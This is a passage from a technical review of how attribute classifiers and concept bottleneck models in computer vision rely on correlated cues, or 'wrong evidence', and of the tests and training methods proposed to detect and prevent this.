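Fircă and colleagues conclude that the probes use the supercategory instead of the attribute when the division allows it. As further evidence, they report that probes in the random division did better on attributes whose positive examples fall mostly in one supercategory, with an average correlation of 0.37. The correlation was only 0.06 when whole supercategories were held out.

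A change in the property's appearance would produce the same pattern. A chair's legs do not look like a dog's, so holding out furniture changes both the property's appearance and the cues correlated with it. An attribute confined to one supercategory is also likely to look similar on all its objects, which makes it easier to learn even for a probe that uses no correlated cues.

Many of the attributes are also not directly visible, such as "is dangerous", "tastes good" and "used by the military". The dataset comes from *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025), which used the language model GPT-4o to judge whether each attribute is a common trait of each concept. Networks trained only on images did about as well as language models, even on attributes of function and general knowledge. Oneata and colleagues caution that a probe for "tastes good" may simply detect food.

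A probe can predict invisible attributes only from correlated cues, so a drop in its score on them is not evidence that the network fails to represent visible attributes. Fircă and colleagues dropped 66 attributes that they could not divide properly, which probably removed the most extreme cases, but the scores in the table still average visible and invisible attributes together.

Oneata and colleagues had measured the same kind of correlation with supercategories before anyone removed attributes. It was 0.594 for CLIP's image features and 0.578 for FastText word vectors, which use no images. Even an untrained copy of SigLIP gave 0.339. So the correlation partly reflects how the attributes are distributed across the concepts, regardless of which features are used.

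Supercategories are large, so Fircă and colleagues also found it hard to give the training and test sets in the strict division similar shares of positive examples. For some attributes, they let the test set grow from a fifth of the concepts to as much as half, which leaves fewer examples for training. Random divisions with the same sizes and shares of positives would show how much of the fall in performance comes from these differences.

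The clusters are a partial check because they are smaller and easier to balance. SigLIP lost 5.1 points with clusters and 12.9 with supercategories, so separating similar concepts seems to matter in itself. Swin-V2 lost 8.9 points with clusters, more than SigLIP, perhaps because Fircă and colleagues formed the clusters from Swin-V2 features. The remaining loss could come from correlated cues, different appearance or imbalance.

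Even a high score would not show what a network represents. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can read almost anything from enough random features. In their simulation, a probe recovered the two hidden variables almost perfectly from about 100 outputs of an untrained network.

### Attribute errors in vision-language models

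Vision-language models, which connect images with text, don't need a separate classifier trained for each attribute, but they can still confuse an attribute with what usually accompanies it. Researchers now often test for this with artificial images of familiar objects that have the wrong attribute, similar to the case in the first row of the table on giraffes and pandas.

Batsell, Tsutsui and Wen (2025), in *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models*, generated 7,236 images of 67 kinds of everyday object. Each kind appears in the same nine colours, three sizes and two textures, so the kind of object gives no clue to its colour. CLIP and SigLIP chose the right colour phrase out of four almost every time. They did much worse on size. For "big", CLIP was right 29.8% of the time and SigLIP 35.2%, where guessing gives 25%. The benchmark defined size as the share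 of the picture that the object fills, which is not quite what people mean when they call an object big.

Models that answer questions about images do worse when an object has an unexpected colour. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models identified the colours of such objects correctly only about 30% of the time. The paper attributes the errors to prior associations between objects and colours, not to a failure to perceive colour.

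*CounterCount* (2026) provides stronger evidence of a correlated cue. It pairs ordinary pictures with altered ones, such as an animal with the wrong number of legs or ears. Models tended to give the usual number for the category. Blurring the picture, which makes the subject harder to recognise, moved their answers away from the usual number. This indicates that the category itself was acting as the cue, since blurring should not have had this effect if the models had failed because the legs looked unfamiliar.

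Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested three small models on 10,791 cases in which the correct answer to a question such as "Is the jacket leather?" was no. They then repeated each question with a blank grey image to measure the model's bias towards "yes" without visual evidence. This bias barely predicted the errors, with rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.18, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the preference for "yes" with the real image.

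The second set of correlations was bound to be high, because a model answers "yes" exactly when it prefers "yes" with the real image. The first set is informative, but it is evidence only against a bias triggered by the question's wording alone. According to *CounterCount*, the bias towards the usual number comes from recognising the subject in the picture, not from its name in the question. A blank image removes that cue, so the test of Zhang and colleagues would classify it as visual evidence.

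Zhang and colleagues also found that models fail in different ways on different attributes. Requiring a stronger preference before accepting a "yes" cut false reports of colours by 11 to 17 percentage points, but it did not help with materials on two of the three models. One model wrongly reported rubber in 44.4% of cases. It wrongly reported steel in 45.5%, but that rate fell to 4.5% when the researchers excluded objects that did look metallic, so most of its apparent errors on steel were labelling errors.

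In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of two seven-billion-parameter models to test whether the right answer was available inside the model when it made a mistake about colour, material or shape. They estimated that 84.4% of one model's errors and 70.0% of the other's occurred even though the model had encoded the evidence for the correct answer. A different appearance would more likely leave that evidence missing or unrecognisable, so these errors suggest that the models failed to use the property.

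Veikherman and colleagues acknowledge that the probes could themselves be relying on correlated cues, so they calculated lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% that allow for imperfect probes. They also increased the models' attention to the object in question, which corrected errors twice as often when the probes had found evidence for the right answer as when they had not.

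## When a correlated cue is legitimate evidence

Feature selection within categories and feature competition are both meant to stop attribute classifiers from using correlated cues, but other researchers have built such cues into their models on purpose. People rely on them too; for example, anyone who recognises a distant bird knows that it has eyes, even if the eyes are too small to see.

### The case against context

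Jayaraman and colleagues argue against correlated cues roughly as follows:

1. New categories combine attributes in ways that the training images did not show, so a cue that worked in training may fail on them.
2. Image search, text description and zero-shot recognition need a classifier's output to mean what the attribute's name says.
3. The output of a classifier that relies on a correlated cue means something else, so the classifier fails at its purpose.

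Some correlations hold even in new combinations, however. The correlation between wheels and metal in a-Pascal did not hold in a-Yahoo because people can also make wheels from wood. Ears and eyes are much more strongly correlated because of anatomy, and a new mammal will almost certainly have both.

A classifier can correctly label an attribute without detecting the named property. For example, "has eye" is true of a distant bird even if the classifier responded only to the bird's outline, and the result would still suit someone searching for animals with eyes.

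The argument against relying on correlated cues is strongest when people want to know about exceptions. The 2009 system of Farhadi and colleagues could report that an aeroplane had no visible wing. A system that infers wings from the rest of the aeroplane will miss this, even if the rule that aeroplanes have wings is very reliable.

### How a co-occurrence model fills in a hidden part

The bird example comes from Wang and Mori's *A Discriminative Latent Model of Object Classes and Attributes* (2010). They doubt that people run an "eye" detector on such a tiny region, and think we infer the eye while recognising the bird. They make the same point about "edible" and "can be sat on", which are hard to define by appearance. A mailbox and a trash can may both be blue, metal and boxy, but we know what each is for once we can name it.

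Their model considers possible descriptions of an image, each consisting of a category and a "yes" or "no" for all 64 attributes. It scores a description by adding up five things:

- how well the image fits the category
- how far a general classifier for each attribute supports the "yes" or "no"
- how far a classifier trained only on that category supports it
- how usual each attribute is for the category
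- how well certain pairs of attributes go together

Using all 2,016 pairs of the 64 attributes would make the search for the best description too slow. Wang and Mori measured how strongly the attributes in each pair depend on each other in the training labels, and kept only the 63 links that join all the attributes into the tree with the strongest total dependence. Each link has four weights, one for each combination of "yes" and "no". For "ear" and "eye", Wang and Mori expected high weights when both are present or both are absent.

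Suppose a cat's ear is hidden. The "eye" classifier adds 2 points for "yes", the "ear" classifier subtracts 0.5 for "yes", and the link adds 1 point if the two answers agree. These numbers are invented.

| Ear | Eye | Classifiers | Link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| no | yes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| yes | no | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| no | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best description includes the ear, which the "ear" classifier alone would have missed. Clear evidence against an ear can still outweigh the link. If the "ear" classifier subtracted 3 points, the top row would fall to 0 and the model would predict an eye but no ear. A link between "wheel" and "metallic" would work the same way, and would make the model more likely to label a wooden carriage metallic.

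Wang and Mori tested whether the model names objects better, but did not report how well it predicts attributes. On a-Pascal, it named 62.2% of objects correctly, compared with 58.8% for a standard classifier without attributes. On a-Yahoo, the figures were 78.7% and 74.4%. But they retrained the model on half of the a-Yahoo images before testing it on the other half, so the correlations were the same in training and testing. The results don't show what happens when they change.

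Wang and Mori also worried that "wheel" classifiers learn metal, which is one reason they added classifiers trained within a single category. Their design keeps much of the context in separate terms that a researcher can inspect or switch off for unfamiliar objects. Neither is possible for a cue contained in the weights of an ordinary classifier. The separation is incomplete, though, because the general attribute classifiers may have learned the same cues, in which case the model counts them twice.

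Jayaraman and colleagues list other models that use co-occurrence, including a 2011 image-search method by Siddiquie, Feris and Davis. They also list *Exploiting Relationship between Attributes for Improved Face Verification* (Song, Tan and Chen, 2012), whose method decides whether two photographs show the same person and gives related attributes, such as "male" and "beard", similar weights in that decision. It doesn't fill in hidden attributes. A 2011 system by Bourdev, Maji and Malik, which Song and colleagues describe, comes closer to doing so. It predicts each attribute from the classifier outputs for all the others and replaces the original output with the result.

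### Hypergraph predictors

Huang, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Hypergraph-regularized Attribute Predictors*, replied directly to the case for decorrelation. They pointed out that "swim" describes an action and is very hard to predict from a photograph if the classifier may not use what "swim" shares with "water". They accepted that decorrelation may suit text description and keyword search, but expected correlations to help with naming objects, including zero-shot recognition. Jayaraman and colleagues had predicted the opposite for zero-shot recognition, counting it among the uses that correlated cues damage.

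Huang and colleagues treat each attribute as a set containing all the training images that have it. A collection of such overlapping sets is called a hypergraph. Their training procedure penalises differences between the predictions for images in the same set:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{e}\sum_{u,v\in e}\frac{w(e)}{\delta(e)}\left\lVert\frac{F_u}{\sqrt{d(u)}}-\frac{F_v}{\sqrt{d(v)}}\right\rVert^2$$

Here $e$ is an attribute, $u$ and $v$ are two images that have it, and $F_u$ is the list of scores that image $u$ gets for all attributes. The number of images with the attribute is $\delta(e)$, the weight $w(e)$ is larger if those images look alike, and $d(u)$ is the sum of the weights $w(e)$ of image $u$'s attributes. The full objective also includes the prediction errors and a penalty on large weights.

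A pair of images that share 30 attributes is counted 30 times in the sum, so the penalty pushes their scores together on every attribute, including those on which they differ. If two animals are similar except that only one is furry, the penalty is smaller when their "furry" scores are close. The method thus encourages each classifier to use whatever cues accompany its attribute.

In a comparison by Huang and colleagues on Animals with Attributes, their method reached an area under the ROC curve of 74.0%, against 63.0% for direct attribute prediction with the same features. The gap almost disappeared when Gan and colleagues reran both methods on features from a newer network. The table gives the area under the curve on unseen categories, in percent. The last column is for a variant that also treats each category as a set of images.

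| Dataset | Direct | Hypergraph | Hypergraph with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 78.9 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| Birds | 72.1 | 74.1 | 73.4 |
| a-Yahoo | 77.4 | 58.2 | 65.2 |

On a-Yahoo, whose makers chose categories that combine attributes in new ways, the hypergraph method fell to 58.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The reruns also give little support to the prediction about zero-shot recognition. The hypergraph method correctly identified 55.6% of the unseen animals, compared with 58.9% for direct attribute prediction. It did slightly better than direct attribute prediction on birds, with 40.7% compared with 39.8%.

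The case against context predicts the drop on a-Yahoo, but the changed correlations may not be the only cause. New categories alone can't explain it, because the test animals and birds were new as well. a-Yahoo also differs from its training set in the source of its photographs, and its categories range from donkeys to mugs. The direct method handled these differences, but the hypergraph method may be more sensitive to them. Instance-level labels seem a less likely cause, because Huang and colleagues used them for videos of social events, and their method correctly identified 44.1% of unseen events, against 35.2% for the direct method.

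Poor tuning is harder to rule out. Gan and colleagues do not report how they weighted the penalty against the prediction errors in the rerun. Huang and colleagues had not tested their method on a-Yahoo, so there was no earlier result to check against. Adding category sets also raised the a-Yahoo score by 7 points, although it should strengthen the category as a cue. A second way of adding the category labels left the score at 58.2%. On animals and birds, the three versions scored within 1.2 points of one another.

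Testing the hypergraph method on held-out a-Pascal images would help to separate these explanations. If it did well there with the same settings, poor tuning would be an unlikely explanation. Until then, the a-Yahoo result is a reason to distrust co-occurrence on unfamiliar combinations, but we can't tell from a single rerun how large the danger is.

### Working with unreliable classifiers

Jayaraman and Grauman left the attribute classifiers as they were and changed how zero-shot recognition uses their outputs. Their system learns how often each classifier is wrong and relies less on those that are wrong more often.

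For each unseen category, the system builds 100 decision trees from the candidates' attribute lists. A tree is a series of questions such as "is the score for 'grey' above 0.5?", and each answer leads to another question or a decision. If the classifiers were perfect, an elephant would always take the "yes" branch for "grey". But if the "grey" classifier gives a high score to only 60% of grey images held back from training, the system sends 60% of the elephant down the "yes" branch and 40% down the "no". It divides an animal that isn't grey according to how often the classifier wrongly gives a high score to images that aren't grey.

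The system favors questions that still separate the categories after this division. If a classifier gives high scores to grey and non-grey images equally often, every category divides in the same proportions, so the tree does not use the question. The system also remeasures the error rates at each branch, using only the held-out images that reached it, so it can account for errors that occur together. For example, if the "furry" and "has flippers" classifiers both respond to water, the new error rates can show that "furry" adds little once the tree has split on "has flippers".

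Jayaraman and Grauman also allowed for hidden parts, since a photograph of a person may not show the person's hands. During training, they changed 15% of the "yes" entries in the attribute lists to "no" for the animals and 30% for a-Yahoo. They did not change the "no" entries, because images rarely show an attribute that the category's list lacks.

The table gives the percentage of images from unseen categories that each system named correctly.

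| System | Animals | a-Yahoo | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 40.5 | 18.1 | 52.5 |
| Trees with error rates from seen categories | 43.0 | 26.0 | 56.2 |
| Trees with error rates from unseen categories | 54.2 | 33.5 | 66.7 |

Knowing the error rates helped on all three datasets. The advantage on animals grew to almost 8 points when the attribute classifiers had only 500 training images and were therefore less reliable.

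The last row shows how much the system loses by measuring errors on familiar categories, though it is not a usable method because it needs labelled images of the unseen ones. A "wheel" classifier that responds to metal makes few errors on cars and buses, so the trees will rely on it, and it will then fail on the carriage. Correlated cues probably explain only part of the loss. Attributes can also look different in new categories, and the last row benefits from using the test images themselves. Jayaraman and Grauman also measured errors on only the seen categories whose attribute lists most resembled those of the unseen ones, but this made almost no difference.

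Modelling error rates protects against mistakes that also occur on familiar categories, while decorrelation is meant to prevent mistakes that appear only when correlations change. Modelling error rates therefore can't replace decorrelation, but a system could use both.

### Inferring and detecting

A classifier *detects* a property if it responds to the part of the image that shows the property. It *infers* the property if it responds to something else and relies on a regularity, such as the fact that birds have eyes. Editing the image can distinguish the two. Painting over a visible eye should change the output of a classifier that detects eyes, but not the output of one that infers them from the outline of a bird.

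In 2010, Farhadi and colleagues built this distinction into a model of animals and vehicles. It has one set of variables for the parts visible in each region of the object and another for the parts the object has, because a dog has legs whether or not they show. The model uses detectors for visible parts and for categories such as "dog" or "four-legged animal" to estimate which of several learned clusters the object belongs to. One cluster might contain four-legged animals lying down and facing left. From the cluster, the model infers the object's other attributes, including some for which it has no detector, such as whether the object can bite. Farhadi and colleagues report that this predicts attributes considerably better than category detectors alone, even for kinds of object absent from training.

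For a cat whose ears are hidden, "no" is correct if the question is whether the photograph shows an ear, and "yes" if it is whether the cat has one. The hard-seen test of Jayaraman and colleagues accepts only "no", so it penalises a model that correctly infers the ears. Zero-shot recognition uses attribute lists that describe the animal, so the inferred "yes" is more useful there. But the albino elephant in the same hard-seen test isn't grey on either reading of the question, so a model that infers "grey" from its shape is wrong.

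The feathers that the decorrelated classifier missed in a low-resolution picture were in view but hard to make out. Using the bird's other parts as evidence seems reasonable here, because unseen species of bird have feathers too. A cue deserves more influence when the property itself is harder to see. In the earlier example of fur and brown, a texture reading that was right 80% of the time had a weight of 1.39. If blur reduced its accuracy to 55%, its weight would fall to 0.20, and even a modest cue should outweigh it.

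Smell isn't visible in a photograph, so a classifier for "smelly" that used no correlated cues would have to guess. The property must either be inferred from those cues or dropped from the vocabulary. "Smelly" classifiers beat guessing on Lampert and colleagues' test animals but not on Liu and Kovashka's carnivores, so whether the inference works depends on the animals. Even a reliable inference would apply to the kind of animal and not to the individual, so the classifier could not distinguish a freshly bathed dog from an unwashed one.

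## Wrong evidence in the concept predictors of bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model shows its user a list of concept values and accepts corrections to them. A radiologist who sees "bone spur: present" will look for the spur in the X-ray, so a value inferred from something else misleads her even when it is right. *Wrong evidence*, the bottleneck model's version of a correlated cue, is input content that a concept predictor relies on although it is not the named property.

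Wrong evidence also interferes with corrections, as *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) explains. If the value for "curved beak" tracks the species rather than the beak, the label predictor learns to treat it as evidence about the species. Someone who inspects the beak and changes the value then enters a number that means something different from the values used in training. Accuracy does little to reveal this problem, because these models usually classify species seen in training, where the cues still work.

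### One list of concepts per species

Koh and colleagues had good reason to replace the labels for individual bird photographs with a majority vote. Each label came from one worker who was not a bird expert, and some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous. They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. They acknowledged that some of the resulting labels are wrong, because parts can be hidden and birds of the same species differ by sex and age.

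The vote gave the bird dataset the same weakness as Animals with Attributes, because a program can get every concept right just by recognising the species. The knee X-rays in the same paper have separate labels for each image, so bottleneck models don't require class-level labels.

Saralajew and colleagues compared the species-level labels with the workers' original labels. The two agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs, and on about 84% of those where the workers said they were certain. Koh and colleagues' concept predictors matched about 97% of the species-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a predictor can match well over 82% of these labels only by reporting what is typical of the species, including concepts that the photograph doesn't show.

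That is somewhat overstated, because some of the disagreement comes from the workers' mistakes, which the vote was meant to remove. If mistakes caused half of the disagreement, a flawless detector would match 91% of the species-level labels. But 97% would still be too high for a predictor that detects only what each photograph shows.

Many papers on concept bottleneck models use datasets with class-level labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted 123 papers on these models since 2020, 72 of which used the bird dataset. The newer version of Animals with Attributes, which also has class-level labels, came second with 22.

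### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues tested whether the background served as wrong evidence. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. In training, each species had its own kind of place, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the places among the species, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains.

They compared a standard network, which predicts the species directly, with three ways of training a bottleneck model. The *independent* model learns its two parts separately, and the second part learns from the true concepts. The *sequential* model learns the second part from the concept predictor's outputs, and the *joint* model learns both parts together. The table gives error rates.

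| Model | Species, original photographs | Species, shuffled places | Concepts, original photographs | Concepts, shuffled places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | none | none |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The bottleneck models were more accurate than the standard network when the places were shuffled, although the standard network had been the most accurate on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each concept, so the concept appears against several kinds of place in training. Each concept is shared by at least ten species, so no single place is a good clue to it.

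The concept predictors probably still used the background to some extent. In training, each species had its own kind of background, so the background determined the whole concept list. The concept error was about twice as high with shuffled backgrounds as on the original photographs, though this comparison is rough because pasting birds onto new backgrounds changes the pictures in other ways too.

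The test can't show whether a "wing colour" predictor uses the wing. Koh and colleagues moved each bird in one piece, so its head, outline and every other clue to its species moved with the wing. A predictor that recognised the species from the bird alone and looked up that species' concepts would have passed without an error. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

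### Attribution maps

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, asked which pixels the bird concepts depend on. An attribution map gives every pixel a number for its contribution to an output. Their main method, *integrated gradients*, starts from a baseline image $x'$ without useful content, here random noise, and moves in small steps to the real image $x$. The contribution of pixel $i$ to concept value $g$ is

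$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

The integral averages the concept value's sensitivity to the pixel along the path, and the factor in front multiplies this average by the change in the pixel's value.

The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. Three methods all failed to highlight the leg for "leg colour", and the maps for "bill shape" concentrated on areas other than the bill. Margeloiu and colleagues used training images on which the models had predicted the concept correctly, so failed predictions do not explain these maps.

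The maps looked much the same for joint and independent models. In an independent model, the concept predictor is never trained to predict the species, so that objective cannot explain the maps, and the class-level concept labels are enough to produce them.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that concepts with similar predicted values often have similar maps. For a picture of a Le Conte's sparrow, one model's maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill resembled one another, although these are different parts of the bird.

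Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing attribution methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. Their evidence, like the marked points of Farhadi and colleagues in 2009, is a small set of pictures. *Grad-CAM*, a popular attribution method for deep networks, assigns importance to cells in a late layer and then stretches the resulting map over the picture. Each cell can carry information from most of the image, so a peak over the wing may reflect what the network computed from the head. Even a perfect map shows only location, so it would look the same for a predictor of "brown" and a predictor of "furry" that both respond to the same patch of coat.

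### Removing the part

A more direct check is to remove the part and see whether the prediction changes. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, edited the bill out of a bird photograph. Their model still predicted with high confidence a black bill, a bill shorter than the head and an "all-purpose" bill shape. Two of the three predictions remained even when they removed the whole head.

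Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, systematically blacked out either the part that a concept names or a part that belongs to a different concept, and measured the average change in the concept value, which runs from 0 to 1. If a predictor uses the named part, the value should change a lot under the first mask and hardly at all under the second.

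| Images | Model | Named part masked | Other part masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Birds | standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Everyday scenes | standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |

On bird images, the two masks had nearly the same effect. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a tail that the mask had covered. Each artificial image contained triangles and squares at fixed positions, and the shape at one position gave no information about the shapes at the others. On these images, the predictor relied mainly on the correct object. This suggests that the correlated concepts and class-level labels in the bird data contribute to the problem, in addition to any effect of the bottleneck design.

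Raman and colleagues also ran a harsher test on the artificial images, in which an algorithm searched for the changes outside the named object that would alter the prediction most. These changes could move a seven-layer model's concept values from one extreme to the other, even though the model had perfect accuracy. Raman and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's concept predictions do not depend only on the part of the image containing the concept. The result shows that such a predictor is fragile, but not that it uses the rest of an ordinary picture, since the masking tests on the same images suggested that it does not.

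Raman and colleagues are too favourable to two newer kinds of model when they suggest that these could be a remedy. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, and probabilistic models add a measure of uncertainty. Both were less vulnerable to the algorithm's changes, but on birds, both hardly reacted when the named part disappeared. Saralajew and colleagues also found that the concept values of embedding models barely change when something covers the part that should support them.

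A small change in the prediction when a part is masked does not prove that the predictor ignores that part. Suppose the wing and the head each add 3 to the log-odds of "brown wing". The predicted probability is 99.8%, and masking the wing lowers it only to 95.3%, even though the wing supplied half of the evidence. Masked images also look unlike any in training, so a large change may be partly due to the black patch. It therefore helps to measure changes in log-odds, and to compare the named part with a control part, as Raman and colleagues did.

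Saralajew and colleagues also tried to prevent wrong evidence by design, computing each concept value from a single small patch of the image so that no other part could influence it. But the predictor still selected the patch, and with class-level labels it used the head as a substitute for the body, wing and tail. The standard "brown wing" classifier that Jayaraman and colleagues examined in 2014 made the same error on this dataset.

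### Concepts that appear together

Heidemann and colleagues examined how strongly two concepts must be correlated before a predictor confuses them. For each pair of bird concepts, they split the test images into those with both concepts or neither and those with only one. A predictor that detects each concept separately should do equally well on both groups. The performance gap was largest for pairs with correlations near 1 or −1. Of the pairs they could test, 119 had a correlation above 0.6.

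This resembles the hard-seen test of 2014 but detects less. It finds a predictor that uses one concept in place of another, but it misses one that recognises the species and outputs the concepts listed for it, because the labels are class-level.

The researchers also used a dataset of German traffic signs, where the numbers 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.64. In their example, removing the 1 from a sign hardly changed either prediction, while removing the 2 changed both.

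To control the correlation, the experiment used generated pictures of two to four solid shapes and tied the presence of one shape to another. As a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) appeared together more often, the model continued to recognise the torus. Its accuracy on the icosphere fell only once the correlation reached about 0.9, or earlier with fewer training images. A few exceptions can therefore be enough for a model to learn two properties separately when both are clearly visible, which agrees with the earlier calculation for fur and brown.

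With a correlation of 1, the two shapes have identical labels, as in the example of the furry brown bears. The model then usually learned the easier shape and used it to predict both. When cubes and toruses always appeared together, accuracy on new, uncorrelated pictures was 100.0% for the torus and 44.0% for the cube. Accuracy on cylinders also fell, to 77.2%, although cylinders were not correlated with either shape. Perhaps training no longer required the network to learn how a cube differs from a cylinder.

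Heidemann and colleagues propose training a separate model for each concept and giving more weight to images that contain only one of the two correlated concepts. They describe their first results as promising. In the earlier example of fur and brown, counting each exception nine times would make colour useless as a clue to fur. The method can't help when the correlation is 1, because there are no exceptions to weight.

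More varied training data has a similar effect. Raman and colleagues changed the share of concept combinations included in the training set, then compared predictions for images that shared one concept but differed in others. With more combinations in training, the predicted value for the shared concept varied less between these images.

They also prove that a concept can be predictable without any of its own evidence. Suppose $s$ facts about other concepts each indicate the right answer at least $1-\alpha$ of the time, and each fact holds in at least a share $\beta$ of the images. Then some predictor that uses only the other concepts has an error of at most

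$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.3$ and ten such facts, this is about 8%. The second term covers images in which none of the facts holds. Multiplying the shares is valid only if the facts occur independently. Bird attributes do not, so the formula is a rough guide for birds. It still shows that high concept accuracy proves little when the concepts are strongly correlated.

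### Swapping predictors between models

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about the birds, judging concept detection on this dataset mostly reliable. They trained five models from different random starting points and connected each concept predictor to the label predictors of the other models. If the concepts meant something different in each model, accuracy should have dropped sharply, but it fell only from 70.7% to 70.2%. The concept predictors also detected each of the 112 concepts well above chance.

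The swap shows that the five predictors produce compatible values, which helps detect leakage, the subject of the next section. It does little to detect wrong evidence, because five predictors that all recognise the species and report its usual concepts would be just as interchangeable. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez acknowledge that concept labels alone don't prevent this kind of error. If wings always appear against a blue background, a predictor may use the background.

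In one of their examples, a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five predictors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Training on the same labels had evidently led them to learn different rules for grey legs, and their disagreement contributed to a wrong species prediction.

### A score for the location of the evidence

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, used attribution maps for measurement rather than just inspection. Their starting example is a "grey forehead" prediction whose map peaks on the bird's underside. Removing the head lowered the predicted probability only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

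Their *concept trustworthiness score* uses the positions of bird parts that come with the dataset. For each image that has a concept, they find the highest point of the concept's map and centre a square of 90 by 90 pixels on it. The prediction counts as a hit if the named part lies inside the square. With $C$ concepts, the set $I_c$ of images that have concept $c$, the part's position $r^{\text{part}}_c(x)$ and the square $r_c(x)$, the score is

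$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x\in I_c}\mathbb{1}\{r^{\text{part}}_c(x)\subseteq r_c(x)\}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Before scoring, they crop the pictures to the bird, so that the square covers a similar share of every bird.

The standard bottleneck model scored between 11.7% and 26.2% with eight networks. The square covers 16% of a picture 224 pixels wide, a common size for these networks. A randomly placed peak would therefore score up to about 16%, and the lowest results are no better than that.

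Huang and colleagues blame the usual practice of averaging a network's features over the whole picture before predicting concepts, which mixes the parts together. Their model compares each of 2,000 learned patterns with every location and uses the best match. Further training terms keep the late layers aligned with positions in the picture. Another term draws concepts about the same part to the same place and separates concepts about different parts.

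That last term makes the groups compete, which the 2014 group penalty did not, because the best place for one group now depends on where the others are. The term requires only a list of which concepts belong to which part. The concept labels still have to tie each group to the right part, because the two groups would be just as far apart if the head concepts relied on the tail and the tail concepts on the head. With all the terms, the model scored on average 40.2 points higher than the standard one.

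Later results for the same method were much worse. The score evidently depends on the network and on how researchers compute the map, so scores from different papers aren't comparable.

### Training on annotated regions

Image-level labels do not specify where the named property is. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the model this information by marking the relevant regions. Farhadi, Endres and Hoiem had already trained detectors on marked parts in 2010. The new method applies the idea inside a bottleneck model and uses the marked regions only during training.

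Each concept $c$ has an evidence map with one value per location $p$. The map comes from the network's features $F(p)$ at that location, and its average over all $|\Omega|$ locations is the concept value $z_c$:

$$e_c(p) = w_c^{T}F(p) + b_c \qquad\qquad z_c = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{p} e_c(p)$$

The values on the map add up directly to the concept value, so no separate attribution method is needed to find out which locations raised it. Three training terms then use the marked regions:

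- The features inside the region must match the weights $w_c$ of their own concept better than those of other concepts.
- The evidence must be positive inside the region and negative outside it.
- Removing the region must lower the concept value more than removing a control region does.

The third term is needed because the features at one location can contain information from elsewhere, so a well-placed map doesn't guarantee that the prediction depends on the part. The program replaces either the named part or a control region with blurred content and noise. Controls are other parts of about the same size, or copies of the marked outline shifted to another place on the object. If $\Delta_t$ is the change in $z_c$ after removing the named part and $\Delta_k$ the change after removing a control, the penalty for one control is

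$$\rho(\Delta_k - \Delta_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(-\Delta_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\psi(\Delta_k)$$

Here $\rho(u) = \log(1+e^{0.25-u})$ is small when $u$ is large, and $\psi$ grows with the size of the change in either direction. The three terms reward a larger drop for the named part than for the control, a drop for the named part, and little change for the control.

For example, suppose a "brown wing" predictor's output falls by 2 when the wing disappears and by 0.1 when the head does. With the head as the control, the penalty is 0.26. If the predictor relies on the head, so that its output falls by 0.1 without the wing and by 2 without the head, the penalty is 3.40.

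Yan and colleagues compared their model with twelve other bottleneck models on six datasets with marked regions. The table gives trustworthiness scores in percent. The last column shows scores for their model without the three region terms.

| Dataset | Best other model | Yan and colleagues | Without region terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (object parts) | 56.0 | 83.2 | 39.9 |
| Pascal-Part (object parts) | 59.5 | 89.7 | 35.6 |
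| MonuMAI (monuments) | 64.5 | 91.0 | 49.2 |
| FunnyBirds (artificial birds) | 88.2 | 99.4 | 33.2 |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 56.2 | 98.4 | 17.8 |
| CelebA (faces) | 91.3 | 99.9 | 64.8 |

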